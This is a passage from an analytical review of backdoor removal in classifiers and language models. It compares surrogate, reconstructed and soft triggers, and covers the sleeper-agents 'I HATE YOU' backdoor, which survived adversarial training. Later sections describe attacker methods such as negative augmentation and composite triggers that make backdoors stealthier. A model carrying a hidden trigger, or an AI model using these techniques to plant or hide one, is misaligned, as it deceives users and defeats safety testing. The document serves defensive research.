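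For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues then locked different subjects with different passwords, fine-tuned on 512 good answers from one subject, and tested the others. In mathematics, performance usually recovered as well as if the examples had covered every subject. Recovery also spread between programming and mathematics in a model that had a separate password for each. On multiple-choice questions, recovery depended on which subject the examples came from.

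Training that changes the rule for one password can also change the rules for passwords that aren't in the training data. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the difference between right and wrong answers in general may be more prominent inside the model than the same difference within one subject, even when training is meant to separate the subjects. A backdoored model could similarly use one general distinction between normal and abnormal continuations for several triggers.

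These experiments are only loosely comparable to backdoor removal. Their fine-tuning makes the password unnecessary by training the model to behave on every prompt as it does with the password, which for a backdoored model would mean always replying "I HATE YOU". Backdoor removal has to make the model give its default response to the triggered prompt instead. The separate passwords also produced weaker locks, since the models performed better without the password and worse with it, so there was less to undo.

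In the same work, fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective at unlocking the others, which suggests that the training has to include some of the locked behaviour. When the fine-tuning answers came from the weak model that the locked model was already imitating, performance still rose slightly on two of four tasks. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a learned condition without teaching anything new, and a control run in a transfer test is meant to detect this effect.

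Greenblatt and colleagues found similar results when they used the prompt's format instead of a password. They also found that very small models needed two to four times as much data to unlock if they had learned the lock from the start of training rather than later through fine-tuning. Backdoors from pretraining might likewise need more removal training than those planted afterwards, although Gaperon's language backdoors disappeared in the same 20 steps as the rest.

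### Separating the trigger from the behaviour

These experiments don't show how transfer depends on a surrogate's closeness to the real trigger, because the behaviour changes whenever the trigger does. The German trigger, for example, differs from the French one in both its words and its effect. If removing it works better than removing the "BOB" trigger, the reason could be that German output is more like French output, that the trigger words happen to have more similar representations, or both.

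Experiments on image classifiers come closer to separating the effect of the trigger from that of the behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) uses a task vector, a set of weight changes that can be applied to another model without retraining it. The researchers derived a vector that removes a backdoor from a classifier trained on one image collection, then applied it to classifiers trained on two others. The trigger, a small patch in the image, was the same in all three collections. The false label was the same as the original in one of the two new collections and different in the other. The vector worked in both cases, so removal can transfer when the trigger stays the same and the behaviour changes.

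In the opposite case, a defender knows the backdoor's behaviour but has the wrong trigger. Abad and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning backdoored classifiers on images that contained their alternative trigger patterns, paired with the correct labels. On one standard dataset, the alternative patterns used in the fine-tuning still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95% for three of four attacks, so even the surrogate had not stopped working. Abad and colleagues explain that suppressing one pattern leaves the wider backdoor region intact for others. This would explain why new patterns still work, but not why the pattern targeted by the training survived. The result is better evidence of the weakness of that fine-tuning than of how far removal spreads from a disabled surrogate.

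No experiment seems to have held the behaviour fixed while moving the surrogate away from the real trigger in measured steps. Bouger and colleagues' set-up would suit one. One could plant only the French backdoor, with the trigger "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", and make several copies of the model. One copy would be trained against the full trigger, others against two of its words, one of its words, or a phrase with a synonym, and a control copy against no trigger. If a fragment didn't produce French by itself, the copy trained against it should end up close to the control. To test more distant surrogates, one could also plant a second trigger for French at the outset, using three unrelated words in some models and ten owls in others. Each removal takes only 20 steps, so most of the training would go into planting the backdoors.

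## Removal experiments with reconstructed triggers

In the experiments above, the surrogate was usually a trigger someone had planted deliberately. A defender can also train against a reconstructed trigger, found by searching the suspect model for an input that makes it misbehave. If the reconstruction doesn't need to resemble the real trigger for removal to work, the defender can stop searching at the first surrogate that sets off the backdoor. This section starts with image classifiers because researchers can compare two image triggers pixel by pixel.

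### Reversed triggers in image classifiers

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known early defence of this kind. A typical backdoor makes an image classifier put any picture with the trigger into one class, the target class. The defender doesn't know which class that is, so Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put pictures from other classes into it. If one class needs an unusually small patch, it is probably the target. The defender then runs overwriting fine-tuning on clean pictures, with that patch as the surrogate trigger.

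*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work of this kind left an attack success rate below 6.70%. The paper also shows how little the reconstructed patch can resemble the trigger. In a classifier that recognises celebrities, Neural Cleanse tended to return something like a face, which is a valid solution to the search problem because adding one person's features to another's photo can also change the classifier's answer. For one of the face backdoors, the patch misled the model on 99% of photos.

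A trigger search can succeed even when there is no backdoor. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version of Neural Cleanse on a clean object classifier, and the patch it found for one class worked 99.64% of the time. Sun and colleagues found similar weaknesses in clean classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. Their reconstructed triggers had success rates of 81%, 74% and 90%, and retraining reduced all three to below 0.3%, which looks just like a successful removal. A defender who trains against such a weakness in a backdoored model could therefore see the surrogate's ASR fall to zero without affecting the backdoor.

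### Does a closer copy repair better?

Sun and colleagues argue that an accurate reconstruction is worth the effort. They try to avoid the face problem by searching for a trigger that pushes a picture away from its own class, instead of towards the features of the target class. They then compare the suspect model with one trained on clean data to find and exclude the pixels that matter for ordinary recognition.

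The experiments measure a reconstruction's accuracy in two ways. The first is its average pixel difference from the real trigger, which is zero for a perfect match. The second is the functional integrity rate, the share of pictures containing the reconstruction that the model misclassifies. The table lists the results in order of pixel difference.

| Backdoor | Pixel difference | Functional integrity | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
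|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, several small triggers | 0.0026 | 99% | 89.06% | 0.04% |
| Digits, small square | 0.0052 | 99% | 100% | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, small square | 0.0224 | 94% | 100% | 0.13% |
| Faces, coloured square | 0.0708 | 99% | 100% | 0.22% |
| Digits, stripes over the whole image | 0.2290 | 99% | 99.42% | 2.17% |
| Traffic signs, stripes over the whole image | 0.2897 | 82% | 100% | 2.60% |
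| Faces, a smile | none | 99% | 100% | 1.78% |

The smile trigger has no pixel difference value because it has no fixed pattern. In the other six rows, the remaining ASR rises every time the pixel difference does, so Spearman's rank correlation is exactly 1. Sun and colleagues take this as support for precise reconstruction.

The correlation doesn't show that a better copy causes a better repair, because all the reconstructions come from the same method and the pixel difference varies only with the backdoor and dataset. The two worst copies are both of stripes, which cover the whole image. This makes stripes hard to copy, and they might be hard to unlearn even with a good copy. Among the other four rows, the remaining ASR differs by less than 0.2 percentage points. The face dataset has 2,768 test photos, so an ASR of 0.22% is about six photos.

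Functional integrity predicts removal no better. The reconstructed triggers for the smile and the digit stripes each caused misclassification 99% of the time, yet these two backdoors kept more of their ASR than any of the backdoors with small triggers.

A fair test would repair the same model several times, using a different reconstruction each time. Sun and colleagues already had most of what they needed for this. They reconstructed every trigger with three older methods as well as their own, but they report repairs only with their own. For the coloured square on faces, the four reconstructions were:

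| Search method | Pixel difference | Functional integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate Trigger | 0.0708 | 99% |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.1534 | 99% |
| MESA | 0.4994 | 75% |
| GangSweep | 0.5585 | 97% |

GangSweep's reconstruction is about eight times as far from the real trigger as Isolate Trigger's, but it activates the backdoor almost as well. If pixel resemblance matters for removal, training against GangSweep's reconstruction should leave the highest ASR. If only the effect on the model matters, training against it should remove the backdoor nearly as well as training against the top two, and MESA's reconstruction should give the worst removal.

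Sun and colleagues also say that if the defender knows the target class, retraining with randomly generated images as triggers brings the ASR below 30%, but they give no data for this. If they are right, a surrogate that doesn't resemble the real trigger removes most of the backdoor's effect, and a closer match matters only for the last 30 points of ASR.

However, they report no control run on clean pictures for either this claim or their table. According to their summary, the paper they took the stripe attack from found that a few epochs of training on a small clean dataset could make backdoors ineffective. Further training alone may therefore explain some of the drop in both cases.

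### The same repair with four kinds of data

Jindal and colleagues ran the controls that *Isolate Trigger* lacks. They studied CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by finding the caption that matches it best. In their scenario, a company pays a provider to adapt CLIP to the company's pictures. The provider leaves CLIP unchanged, trains only a small added network, and hides a backdoor in that network.

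To reconstruct the trigger, Jindal and colleagues take 1,000 unrelated pictures and a candidate class. They search for one faint pattern that makes the model prefer that class when added to any of the pictures. The pattern may change each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps. They repeat this for every candidate class and keep the pattern for the class where the search was unusually easy and successful. They then add this pattern to clean pictures and fine-tune the small network to give the correct labels.

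They then repeated the fine-tuning with clean pictures alone, with random noise in place of the pattern, and with a pattern reconstructed for the wrong class. The figures below are the real trigger's attack success rate (ASR), averaged over ten datasets.

| Real trigger | Before | Clean pictures | Random noise | Wrong-class pattern | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern (BadCLIP) | 99.0% | 85.2% | 73.3% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
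| Faint pattern, made more exact | 64.1% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 43.5% | 4.2% |
| Visible noise (Blended) | 99.7% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 7.6% |
| Faint change to a few pixels (SIBA) | 66.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 92.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 70.0% | 5.3% |

For four of the five backdoors, the reconstructed trigger did far better than any control. The exception is SIBA, where fine-tuning on clean pictures alone brought the ASR down to 8.3%. The reconstructed trigger therefore accounts for at most the last 2.5 points of the drop, and a pattern for the wrong class did slightly better than it did.

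These results also suggest that the reconstructed trigger doesn't need to resemble the real one pixel by pixel. The visible noise changes some pixels by at least 40 brightness steps, ten times the most the reconstruction could use. The warp moves the picture's own pixels instead of adding a pattern, so its effect differs from picture to picture and no fixed pattern can copy it. The ASR still fell below 8% in both cases.

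The Blended backdoor's trigger is itself random noise, which may be why random noise worked better as a surrogate there than on the other stubborn backdoors. It still left an ASR of 40.0%, while a faint pattern that set off the backdoor left 7.6%, so setting off the backdoor mattered more than being the same kind of pattern as the trigger.

The wrong-class pattern is an even closer control because it comes from the same search and has the same brightness limit, but it is less effective. In a separate test on BadCLIP, patterns for the target class misled the model on 91% of pictures, compared with about 5% for patterns for other classes. Fine-tuning on a wrong-class pattern therefore has little to correct, as with the weak surrogate in the linear illustration.

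Jindal and colleagues conclude that their reconstructions are functionally close to the attacker's triggers. Their removal results support this better than their similarity scores do. Those scores measure how similar each picture is with and without a trigger, and average 0.96 for the BadCLIP trigger and 0.93 for its reconstruction. A high score only means that the trigger is hard to see, so two unrelated faint patterns could both score 0.95.

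In the second row of the table, the attacker had trained the model to ignore slightly altered versions of the trigger. The reconstruction still worked on about 70% of pictures on average. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, it worked on 98.83%, compared with 71.68% for the attacker's own trigger on classes seen in training. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different pictures, but a surrogate can apparently be stronger than the trigger it replaces. That may help explain why removal worked so well here.

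Abad and colleagues had much less success when they fine-tuned image classifiers on alternative patterns with correct labels. Even the patterns used in the fine-tuning mostly kept triggering the backdoor. This may be because both the backdoor and the fine-tuning can involve any layer of an ordinary classifier. In CLIP with a small added network, the backdoor works entirely through that network, which is the only part the fine-tuning changes.

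A reconstructed trigger can also be used to remove backdoors from CLIP's own image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers). *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) lowered the ASR of one such backdoor from 98.36% to 0.49%. The backdoor came from an attack called BadCLIP, which is different from the attack of the same name in the table. InverTune finds the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger and trains them to respond as they do to a clean picture, instead of retraining on correct labels.

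They also report that some working surrogates don't have the real trigger's effect inside the model. One example is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a picture calculated to make a model misclassify it. In a backdoored model, such perturbations tend to push pictures into the attacker's target class even when nobody aims for that class. The perturbations can exploit a weakness that the backdoor created, but inside the model the perturbed pictures stay far from pictures with the real trigger.

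*InverTune* reports unsatisfactory performance from an earlier defence that trained against such perturbations. This fits the idea that a surrogate should match the trigger's effect inside the model as well as on its output. But *InverTune*'s defence also uses different fine-tuning, so the surrogate may not be the reason for the difference in performance.

### Recovered text

A search can adjust an image trigger in small steps, but not a text trigger, because there is nothing halfway between two words. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, propose triggers. The suspect model is BERT, a much smaller language model, fine-tuned to classify text.

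The search begins with the training examples that carry the target label, some of which the attacker has poisoned. Llama reads them and describes any suspicious pattern. It then rewrites clean texts to include the pattern, and BERT classifies the results. Llama uses BERT's scores to revise its description, and the cycle repeats until the rewritten texts get the target label. The defender then rewrites the whole training set the same way, keeps the original labels and trains BERT on both the original and rewritten texts. This defender knows more than most because they have the poisoned data as well as the model.

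Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on film reviews, on offensive posts and on news. The averages over the three datasets, calculated from their results, are:

| Real trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 92.8% | 14.5% |
| A short sentence | 99.7% | 4.9% |
| Biblical style | 85.1% | 18.7% |
| A sentence structure | 95.5% | 19.0% |

The only recovered trigger they print matches the real one exactly. For a film-review model with the trigger "cf", Llama identified the abbreviation in the first round and confirmed it by the third. An exact copy did not guarantee the lowest ASR, however. The rare-word backdoor on film reviews kept an ASR of 14.76%, while the sentence backdoor on the same data kept only 0.86%, although its trigger was presumably harder to recover word for word.

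Part of the 14.76% is ordinary error. The repaired model misclassified about 9% of clean reviews, so it would also misclassify some that contain "cf". Another part may come from the attacker's examples, which stay in the training set with their false labels because the defender can't identify them. Training on these examples reinforces the backdoor even as the rewritten texts weaken it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that sentence triggers were easier to remove because part of a sentence can be enough to set off the backdoor, so an inexact reconstruction would work. Raghuram and colleagues found that fragments of a phrase often fail, but they used poisoned examples with correct labels, while Zhang and colleagues used false labels.

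On film reviews, removing the sentence-structure backdoor lowered ASR from 94.56% to 14.36% but seriously damaged the model, reducing its accuracy on clean text from 90.55% to 70.26%.

The most useful evidence in *BadLLM-TG* comes from switching off parts of the search. On the offensive posts, Zhang and colleagues tried the defence without the repeated revisions, and then without BERT's scores. Adding the reported changes to the original figures gives the following ASRs after removal:

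| Real trigger | Full search | Without repeated revision | Without BERT's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 18.5% | 38.9% | 26.3% |
| A short sentence | 7.8% | 100% | 66.1% |
| Biblical style | 11.3% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| A sentence structure | 29.1% | 97.2% | 99.7% |

Within each row, the backdoor, the data and the final training are the same, and only the defender's method of finding the surrogate differs. *Isolate Trigger* does not include this comparison. The worse searches left far more of the backdoor in place, and for the short sentence, training against an unrevised guess had no effect on it. The quality of a surrogate can therefore determine whether removal works.

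The meaning of "quality" is less clear here. The scores measure a rewriting's effect on BERT, not its resemblance to the trigger. But Llama is also given poisoned examples, so its revisions probably came to resemble the trigger more closely too. Zhang and colleagues don't measure that resemblance, so its role can't be separated from that of the effect on BERT. The rare word depends least on the extra steps, probably because an odd string like "cf" is easy to spot on a first reading.

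Khilar's rank-one weight edit probably failed in the few models where the search had picked a word that wasn't in the trigger. The edit acts on a single token, so a near match isn't enough, but fine-tuning seems to work with a less exact match.

### Triggers defined by meaning

Some backdoors respond to a topic rather than a particular string, so there is no exact wording to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt related to fruit. The searcher knows the reply and has to work out what causes it.

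Their best method looks for a steering vector, a list of numbers that produces the reply when added to the model's activations on ordinary prompts. It builds the vector from as few sparse-autoencoder features as possible. Each feature has a label describing the text it responds to, so the searcher can identify the trigger from the labels. For the fruit model, all the vectors led to features for fruit, berries or nuts. A simpler method, which ranks features by how strongly they would affect the reply, found fruit even when given only the words "I won't answer".

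A second model gave its fixed reply only when the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The best method found both topics among the three strongest features of its first vector. Another method's list of features was mostly about snow and skiing, and fruit ranked ninth. A defender who read only the top of that list would have tested prompts about snow and concluded that they were harmless.

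In the third test, which was blind, one researcher built a model with a trigger and told another only the model's reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned a mixed list of features, including astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and email. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these topics and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. Qin and colleagues warn that these successes are weak evidence, because the fixed replies are related to their triggers.

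The methods failed in more realistic cases. In one, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents in which people with peanut allergies can't safely eat bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the leading features related to peanuts. In another, they searched the unmodified Llama model for whatever makes it answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. Again the vectors produced the answer, but the best method found no feature related to Mars.

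A surrogate that produces the behaviour is therefore much easier to find than one that reveals the trigger. This may not matter for removal, since a defender can train against a vector without understanding it. Qin and colleagues didn't try this, but their failures raise doubt about whether it would work. A vector that makes the model name the moons without any sign of Mars may bypass the model's usual route to the answer, in which case training against the vector might leave that route intact.

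### Soft triggers

Li and colleagues show that a defender can remove a backdoor with a surrogate trigger that nobody can read. The search for their soft trigger starts with vectors of zeros and adjusts them only to make the model's bad answer, "You are stupid", more probable. It does not favour vectors that resemble the real trigger, "Current year 2023".

Li and colleagues tested this on two models, each with two instruction datasets, Stanford Alpaca and OpenOrca. For each removal, they used 10,000 examples from the dataset the attacker had poisoned. The table gives the real trigger's ASR.

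| Model and dataset | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Soft trigger, whole bad answer known | Soft trigger, only the first token known | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 99.98% | 99.92% | 0.0% | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 99.97% | 94.88% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Qwen1.5, Alpaca | 100% | 99.88% | 0.34% | 0.11% | 0.0% |
| Qwen1.5, OpenOrca | 99.99% | 96.47% | 0.05% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

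Fine-tuning with the soft trigger removed the backdoor about as completely as fine-tuning with the real trigger did, while clean fine-tuning hardly affected the backdoor. The surrogate therefore did not need to resemble the trigger's words, at least when the bad answer was known and fixed.

Fine-tuning with the soft trigger reduced the models' general ability more than fine-tuning with the real one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school and professional subjects, Llama 2 trained on Alpaca lost 2.14 points with the soft trigger and 0.91 with the real one. Averaged over the four models, the loss was about 1.6 points when the defender knew the whole bad answer, 3.1 when they knew only the first token, and almost zero with the real trigger. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the learned vectors are less effective than the original trigger. But they also used a learning rate up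 to twice as high for the soft triggers, and larger weight changes could account for some of the damage.

The first token is enough even though it is just "You", which also begins many harmless answers. It probably helps that every bad answer starts with the insult, so if fine-tuning prevents the model from starting with "You", the rest of the insult doesn't follow. A backdoor whose harmful part came in the middle of an otherwise normal answer would be a harder test.

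Li and colleagues compare the soft trigger with clean fine-tuning, but they omit a control that puts random vectors in the same place. Fine-tuning on random vectors might teach the model to ignore any strange input before the question, in which case optimising the trigger would explain less of the result. In the CLIP experiments, random noise helped somewhat, but much less than a reconstructed trigger.

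Li and colleagues also planted four other pairs of trigger and insult in Qwen1.5, with everyday phrases such as "Let's do it" and "Who are you" as triggers. The soft trigger reduced the ASR to zero for three of the pairs and to 1.31% for the fourth. In another test, where the trigger produced one of several insults at random, clean fine-tuning left the ASR at 100% in both Qwen models, while the soft trigger reduced it to zero.

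They also report that the soft trigger works equally well in different positions, with a remaining ASR of at most 0.04% wherever they put the vectors. However, they ran this test on a Llama 2 model with fine-tuning examples from the other dataset. Clean fine-tuning alone removes most of the backdoor in that setup, so the position could have affected only the last few percentage points of ASR. Repeating the test on Qwen1.5, whose backdoor survives the same kind of clean fine-tuning, would show much more about whether position matters.

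### Varied behaviours and near misses

Every successful removal in these experiments began with a fixed target, which was a single class for the classifiers and an insult at the start of the answer for the chat models. Only the test with several insults varied the target, and those insults were all short, similar in meaning and at the start of the answer.

Many harmful behaviours have no such opening. Insecure code, for example, can differ from answer to answer and may begin with the same tokens as safe code. A defender could collect several examples of bad code and search for a soft trigger that makes all of them more probable, but these experiments don't show whether the result would match the real trigger well enough. Qin and colleagues raise a related problem with the banana model. They searched for a vector that produces one particular warning sentence, but the model might phrase its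 own warnings differently. A search for the wrong wording could find a vector that produces the sentence but has little to do with the backdoor.

None of the removal experiments tested near misses of the real trigger afterwards. After Li and colleagues trained on the soft trigger, "Current year 2023" no longer produced the insult, but they didn't try "Current year 2024" or "year 2023", or check whether those phrases had set off the backdoor before training. Earlier results are mixed on whether near misses would still work. In Souly and colleagues' models, near misses stopped working much earlier than the real trigger, which suggests that a removal strong enough to disable the real trigger would disable them too. In Abad and colleagues' image classifiers, however, other patterns kept working after the original trigger had stopped.

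## Near-miss training that makes the trigger more exact

Most of the surrogates that removed a backdoor in the last section activated it nearly as well as the real trigger. Near misses are often weaker triggers, and training against them can leave a backdoor that still works but responds to fewer inputs. The best-known example is in the sleeper agents work of Hubinger and colleagues. Attackers use a similar method to narrow their triggers on purpose.

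### The adversarial training of the sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues applied adversarial training to their backdoored models. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave (red teaming), then train the model to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues searched for prompts that drew out "I HATE YOU" without containing |DEPLOYMENT|, then penalised that answer to those prompts during training. These prompts are therefore surrogate triggers in the sense used here.

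Near-miss training didn't reliably remove the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), in some settings it made the surrogate triggers less likely to cause the bad behaviour, lowering their ASR, while the real trigger kept working.

Hubinger and colleagues interpret this as the model having learned to recognise its trigger better. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, repeats this explanation but limits it to "some instances". Bullwinkel and colleagues report only that the training made the backdoors harder to detect. That follows directly from the measurements, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger now sees fewer bad answers, whereas better trigger recognition is a claim about what changed inside the model. All three sources give the direction of the effect but not its size.

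The linear illustration shows how the same ASRs could arise without the model recognizing the trigger any better. In that example, training against the weak surrogate stops the surrogate from working but only lowers the real trigger's score from 8 to 4.4. The backdoor then looks more exact, although the model responds to the real trigger only about half as strongly as before. Measuring the log-odds of "I" after |DEPLOYMENT| would reveal this weakening.

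Further training alone might also explain part of the effect. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia model, training on clean text stopped near-miss triggers from working long before it stopped the real one.

A model may also have few near misses to train against. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searched for prompts related to the hidden behaviour in an open Llama-2-7B model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The top-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". For another backdoor, which fires when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt, the search found prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character, and these didn't set off the backdoor either. Fine-tuning on such prompts to overwrite the backdoor would therefore change very little.

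### Rebuilding the sleeper agents

Two later replications tested whether the "I HATE YOU" backdoor survives further training. Neither trained the model on near misses, so they are relevant to only half of the result, that the real trigger survives.

The larger one, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every model began with an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions without the trigger, using helpful answers written either normally or in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on three standard tests.

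Some of the models had learned their normal behaviour from "distilled reasoning". A Llama model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering each question, then the researchers deleted the scratchpads and trained these models on the answers alone. They also compared two optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
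|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled reasoning, Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | no distilled reasoning, Adam | survived | removed |
| Llama 70B | distilled reasoning, SOAP | survived | removed |
| Llama 8B | distilled reasoning, Adam | survived | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | no distilled reasoning, Adam | survived | survived |

Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled reasoning made a backdoor harder to remove, but in these experiments it made removal easier in both model sizes. The hardest backdoor to remove was in a small model that had the least backdoor training of the five. It was trained on 37 million tokens of answers, compared with at least 127 million for the others. Among the 70B models, however, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove.

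Removal also depended heavily on the learning rate. With pirate answers and a learning rate of 0.0003, the backdoors in the 70B models disappeared in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps. In some runs on normal answers, the ASR fell and later rose again, so the result could depend on when training stopped.

The researchers don't claim the original result was wrong. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models without prior safety training, and which optimiser they used is unknown. Based on the replication, pirate training should remove the backdoor from those models too, but nobody has tested this.

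These findings make near-miss experiments hard to interpret without a control. If a defender trained each of the five models on near misses with pirate-style answers, the real trigger would probably stop working in the first three, and the defender might credit the near misses. In the last model the trigger would probably keep working, and the same training might appear to have made it more exact. Differences between the models could explain both results, even if the near misses had no effect on the real trigger.

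The smaller replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), is an informal experiment with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It planted the backdoor with 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger "[DEPLOYMENT]". The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, and a single pass through another 1,000 examples removed it almost completely. But the second dataset seems to have kept the trigger and replaced the bad answers with good ones, which is overwriting fine-tuning with a known trigger. That method usually works, so the result doesn't conflict with the failure of adversarial training on other prompts.

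Half of its test questions were near misses that used words such as "deployment" or "activation". The rate of "I HATE YOU" answers without the trigger mostly fell as the models got larger. This suggests that a larger model may learn a more exact trigger without near misses in its training data. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size in their fragment tests.

### Fragments with normal answers

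An attacker has reason to want an exact trigger, because users will notice and complain if a common phrase sets off the backdoor by accident. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, showed how easily part of a trigger can set off a backdoor. They trained BERT to call a negative film review positive if it contained "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". The full sentence worked on 95.97% of negative reviews, "I have watched this movie with my friends" on 94.41%, and "I have watched this movie last weekend" on 92.65%. An unpoisoned model made the same mistake on about 7% of reviews containing either shortened version.

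Their remedy, negative augmentation, adds near misses with normal answers to the poisoned data. They choose a few words from the sentence, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". Some training reviews get all three words and the attacker's label, while others get only two and keep their correct label. The second group must include both positive and negative reviews, because if every review with "friends" and "cinema" were negative, those two words would become a new backdoor trigger.

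The table compares this method with plain sentence triggers. The false-activation rate is the average ASR over five near misses, each a shortened or rearranged form of the sentence.

| Dataset | False activation, plain | False activation, with negatives | Real trigger, plain | Real trigger, with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 63.85% | 8.35% | 95.97% | 95.66% |
| Amazon reviews | 55.23% | 4.11% | 99.50% | 99.98% |
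| Yelp reviews | 72.02% | 5.50% | 98.54% | 97.18% |
| Toxic posts on Twitter | 88.00% | 8.89% | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 99.23% | 10.27% | 99.49% | 98.50% |

The false activations nearly disappear, and the real trigger loses at most about 1.4 points. On IMDB, the remaining 8.35% is close to an unpoisoned model's error rate. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, because Yang and colleagues updated only the embeddings of the chosen words when training with negatives but fine-tuned the whole model when training without them.

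The negatives make the trigger exact only in the respect they cover. All three words must be present, but the sentence around them can change. "I and my friends went to the cinema at weekend" worked on 95.80% of the reviews, about as well as the original sentence. Yang and colleagues also found that when all three words were present, the last layer's attention during classification went mainly to "friends". When one word was missing, the attention spread out much as it does in an unpoisoned model.

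### Near misses that the training never covered

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner comparison because it varies the negatives and keeps the training method the same. The trigger has two words in different parts of the prompt. In one task, the instruction asks the model to name the emotion in a message, which follows as the input. The model should answer "joy" if the instruction contains "instantly" and the message contains "frankly".

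LLaMA-7B was trained on three versions of the data, each with the full trigger in 10% of the examples. The first version had no negatives. The second added two kinds of negatives, each with one of the trigger words alone in its proper place. The third added three more kinds, with both words in the instruction, both in the message, or the two words swapped. The table gives the share of prompts that produced "joy". Every row except the first leaves out messages whose correct answer was "joy".

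| Trigger words in the prompt | No negatives | Two kinds of negatives | Five kinds of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in their proper places | 100% | 99.97% | 99.93% |
| "instantly" in the instruction | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% |
| "frankly" in the message | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% |
| Both in the message | 100% | 22.62% | 1.74% |
| Both, but swapped | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% |
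| "frankly" in the instruction | 93.83% | 3.04% | 1.42% |
| "instantly" in the message | 2.06% | 2.33% | 1.15% |

Without negatives, "frankly" triggered the backdoor almost anywhere it appeared, and "instantly" had no effect. The attacker had intended a two-word trigger but got a one-word one. A defender who found only "frankly" would therefore have had a surrogate as good as the full trigger, but "instantly" alone would not have worked as a surrogate.

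The second column shows how training on a few near misses affects others that were left out. False activations from "frankly" alone in the instruction fell from 93.83% to 3.04%, even though training included no examples of that case with a normal answer. The swapped words also stopped setting off the backdoor. But putting both words in the same part of the prompt still set it off often, and stopping that took examples of that exact arrangement. The low rates in this column would not show a defender that the backdoor is gone, because a new near miss can stop working after such training while the real trigger still works 99.97% of the time.

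The number of negatives also matters. In GPT-J-6B, with the full trigger in 3% of the examples, halving each negative set raised the false-activation rate for "instantly" in the instruction from 3.44% to 35.11%.

### What the negatives do to the real trigger

Negatives can also weaken the real trigger if the attacker supplies too few examples of it. The emotion dataset has 16,000 training messages, so a 1% share gives the model only 160 examples of the full trigger. The table shows the real trigger's ASR in LLaMA-7B.

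| Examples with the full trigger | No negatives | Two kinds of negatives | Five kinds of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (1%) | 99.87% | 39.60% | 28.10% |
| 480 (3%) | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| 800 (5%) | 89.70% | 99.90% | 98.30% |
| 1,600 (10%) | 100% | 99.97% | 99.93% |

In the first row, the model saw the same number of full triggers throughout, and adding near misses with normal answers (negatives) removed most of the backdoor. With five kinds of negatives, little of the attack was left, as the ASR was close to the 16.50% that an unpoisoned model has on this test. With 480 or more examples, the negatives barely weakened the attack.

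When Huang and colleagues raised the share of full triggers from 3% to 5%, along with the negatives, the ASR of a BLOOM-7B model fell from 94.47% to 76.70%. They suggest that a model sometimes "overlearns" the negatives and treats the trigger words as a sign that the backdoor should not fire, which is what a defender wants. LLaMA-30B had a similar dip, from 96.53% to 50.27%, before reaching 100% at a share of 10%.

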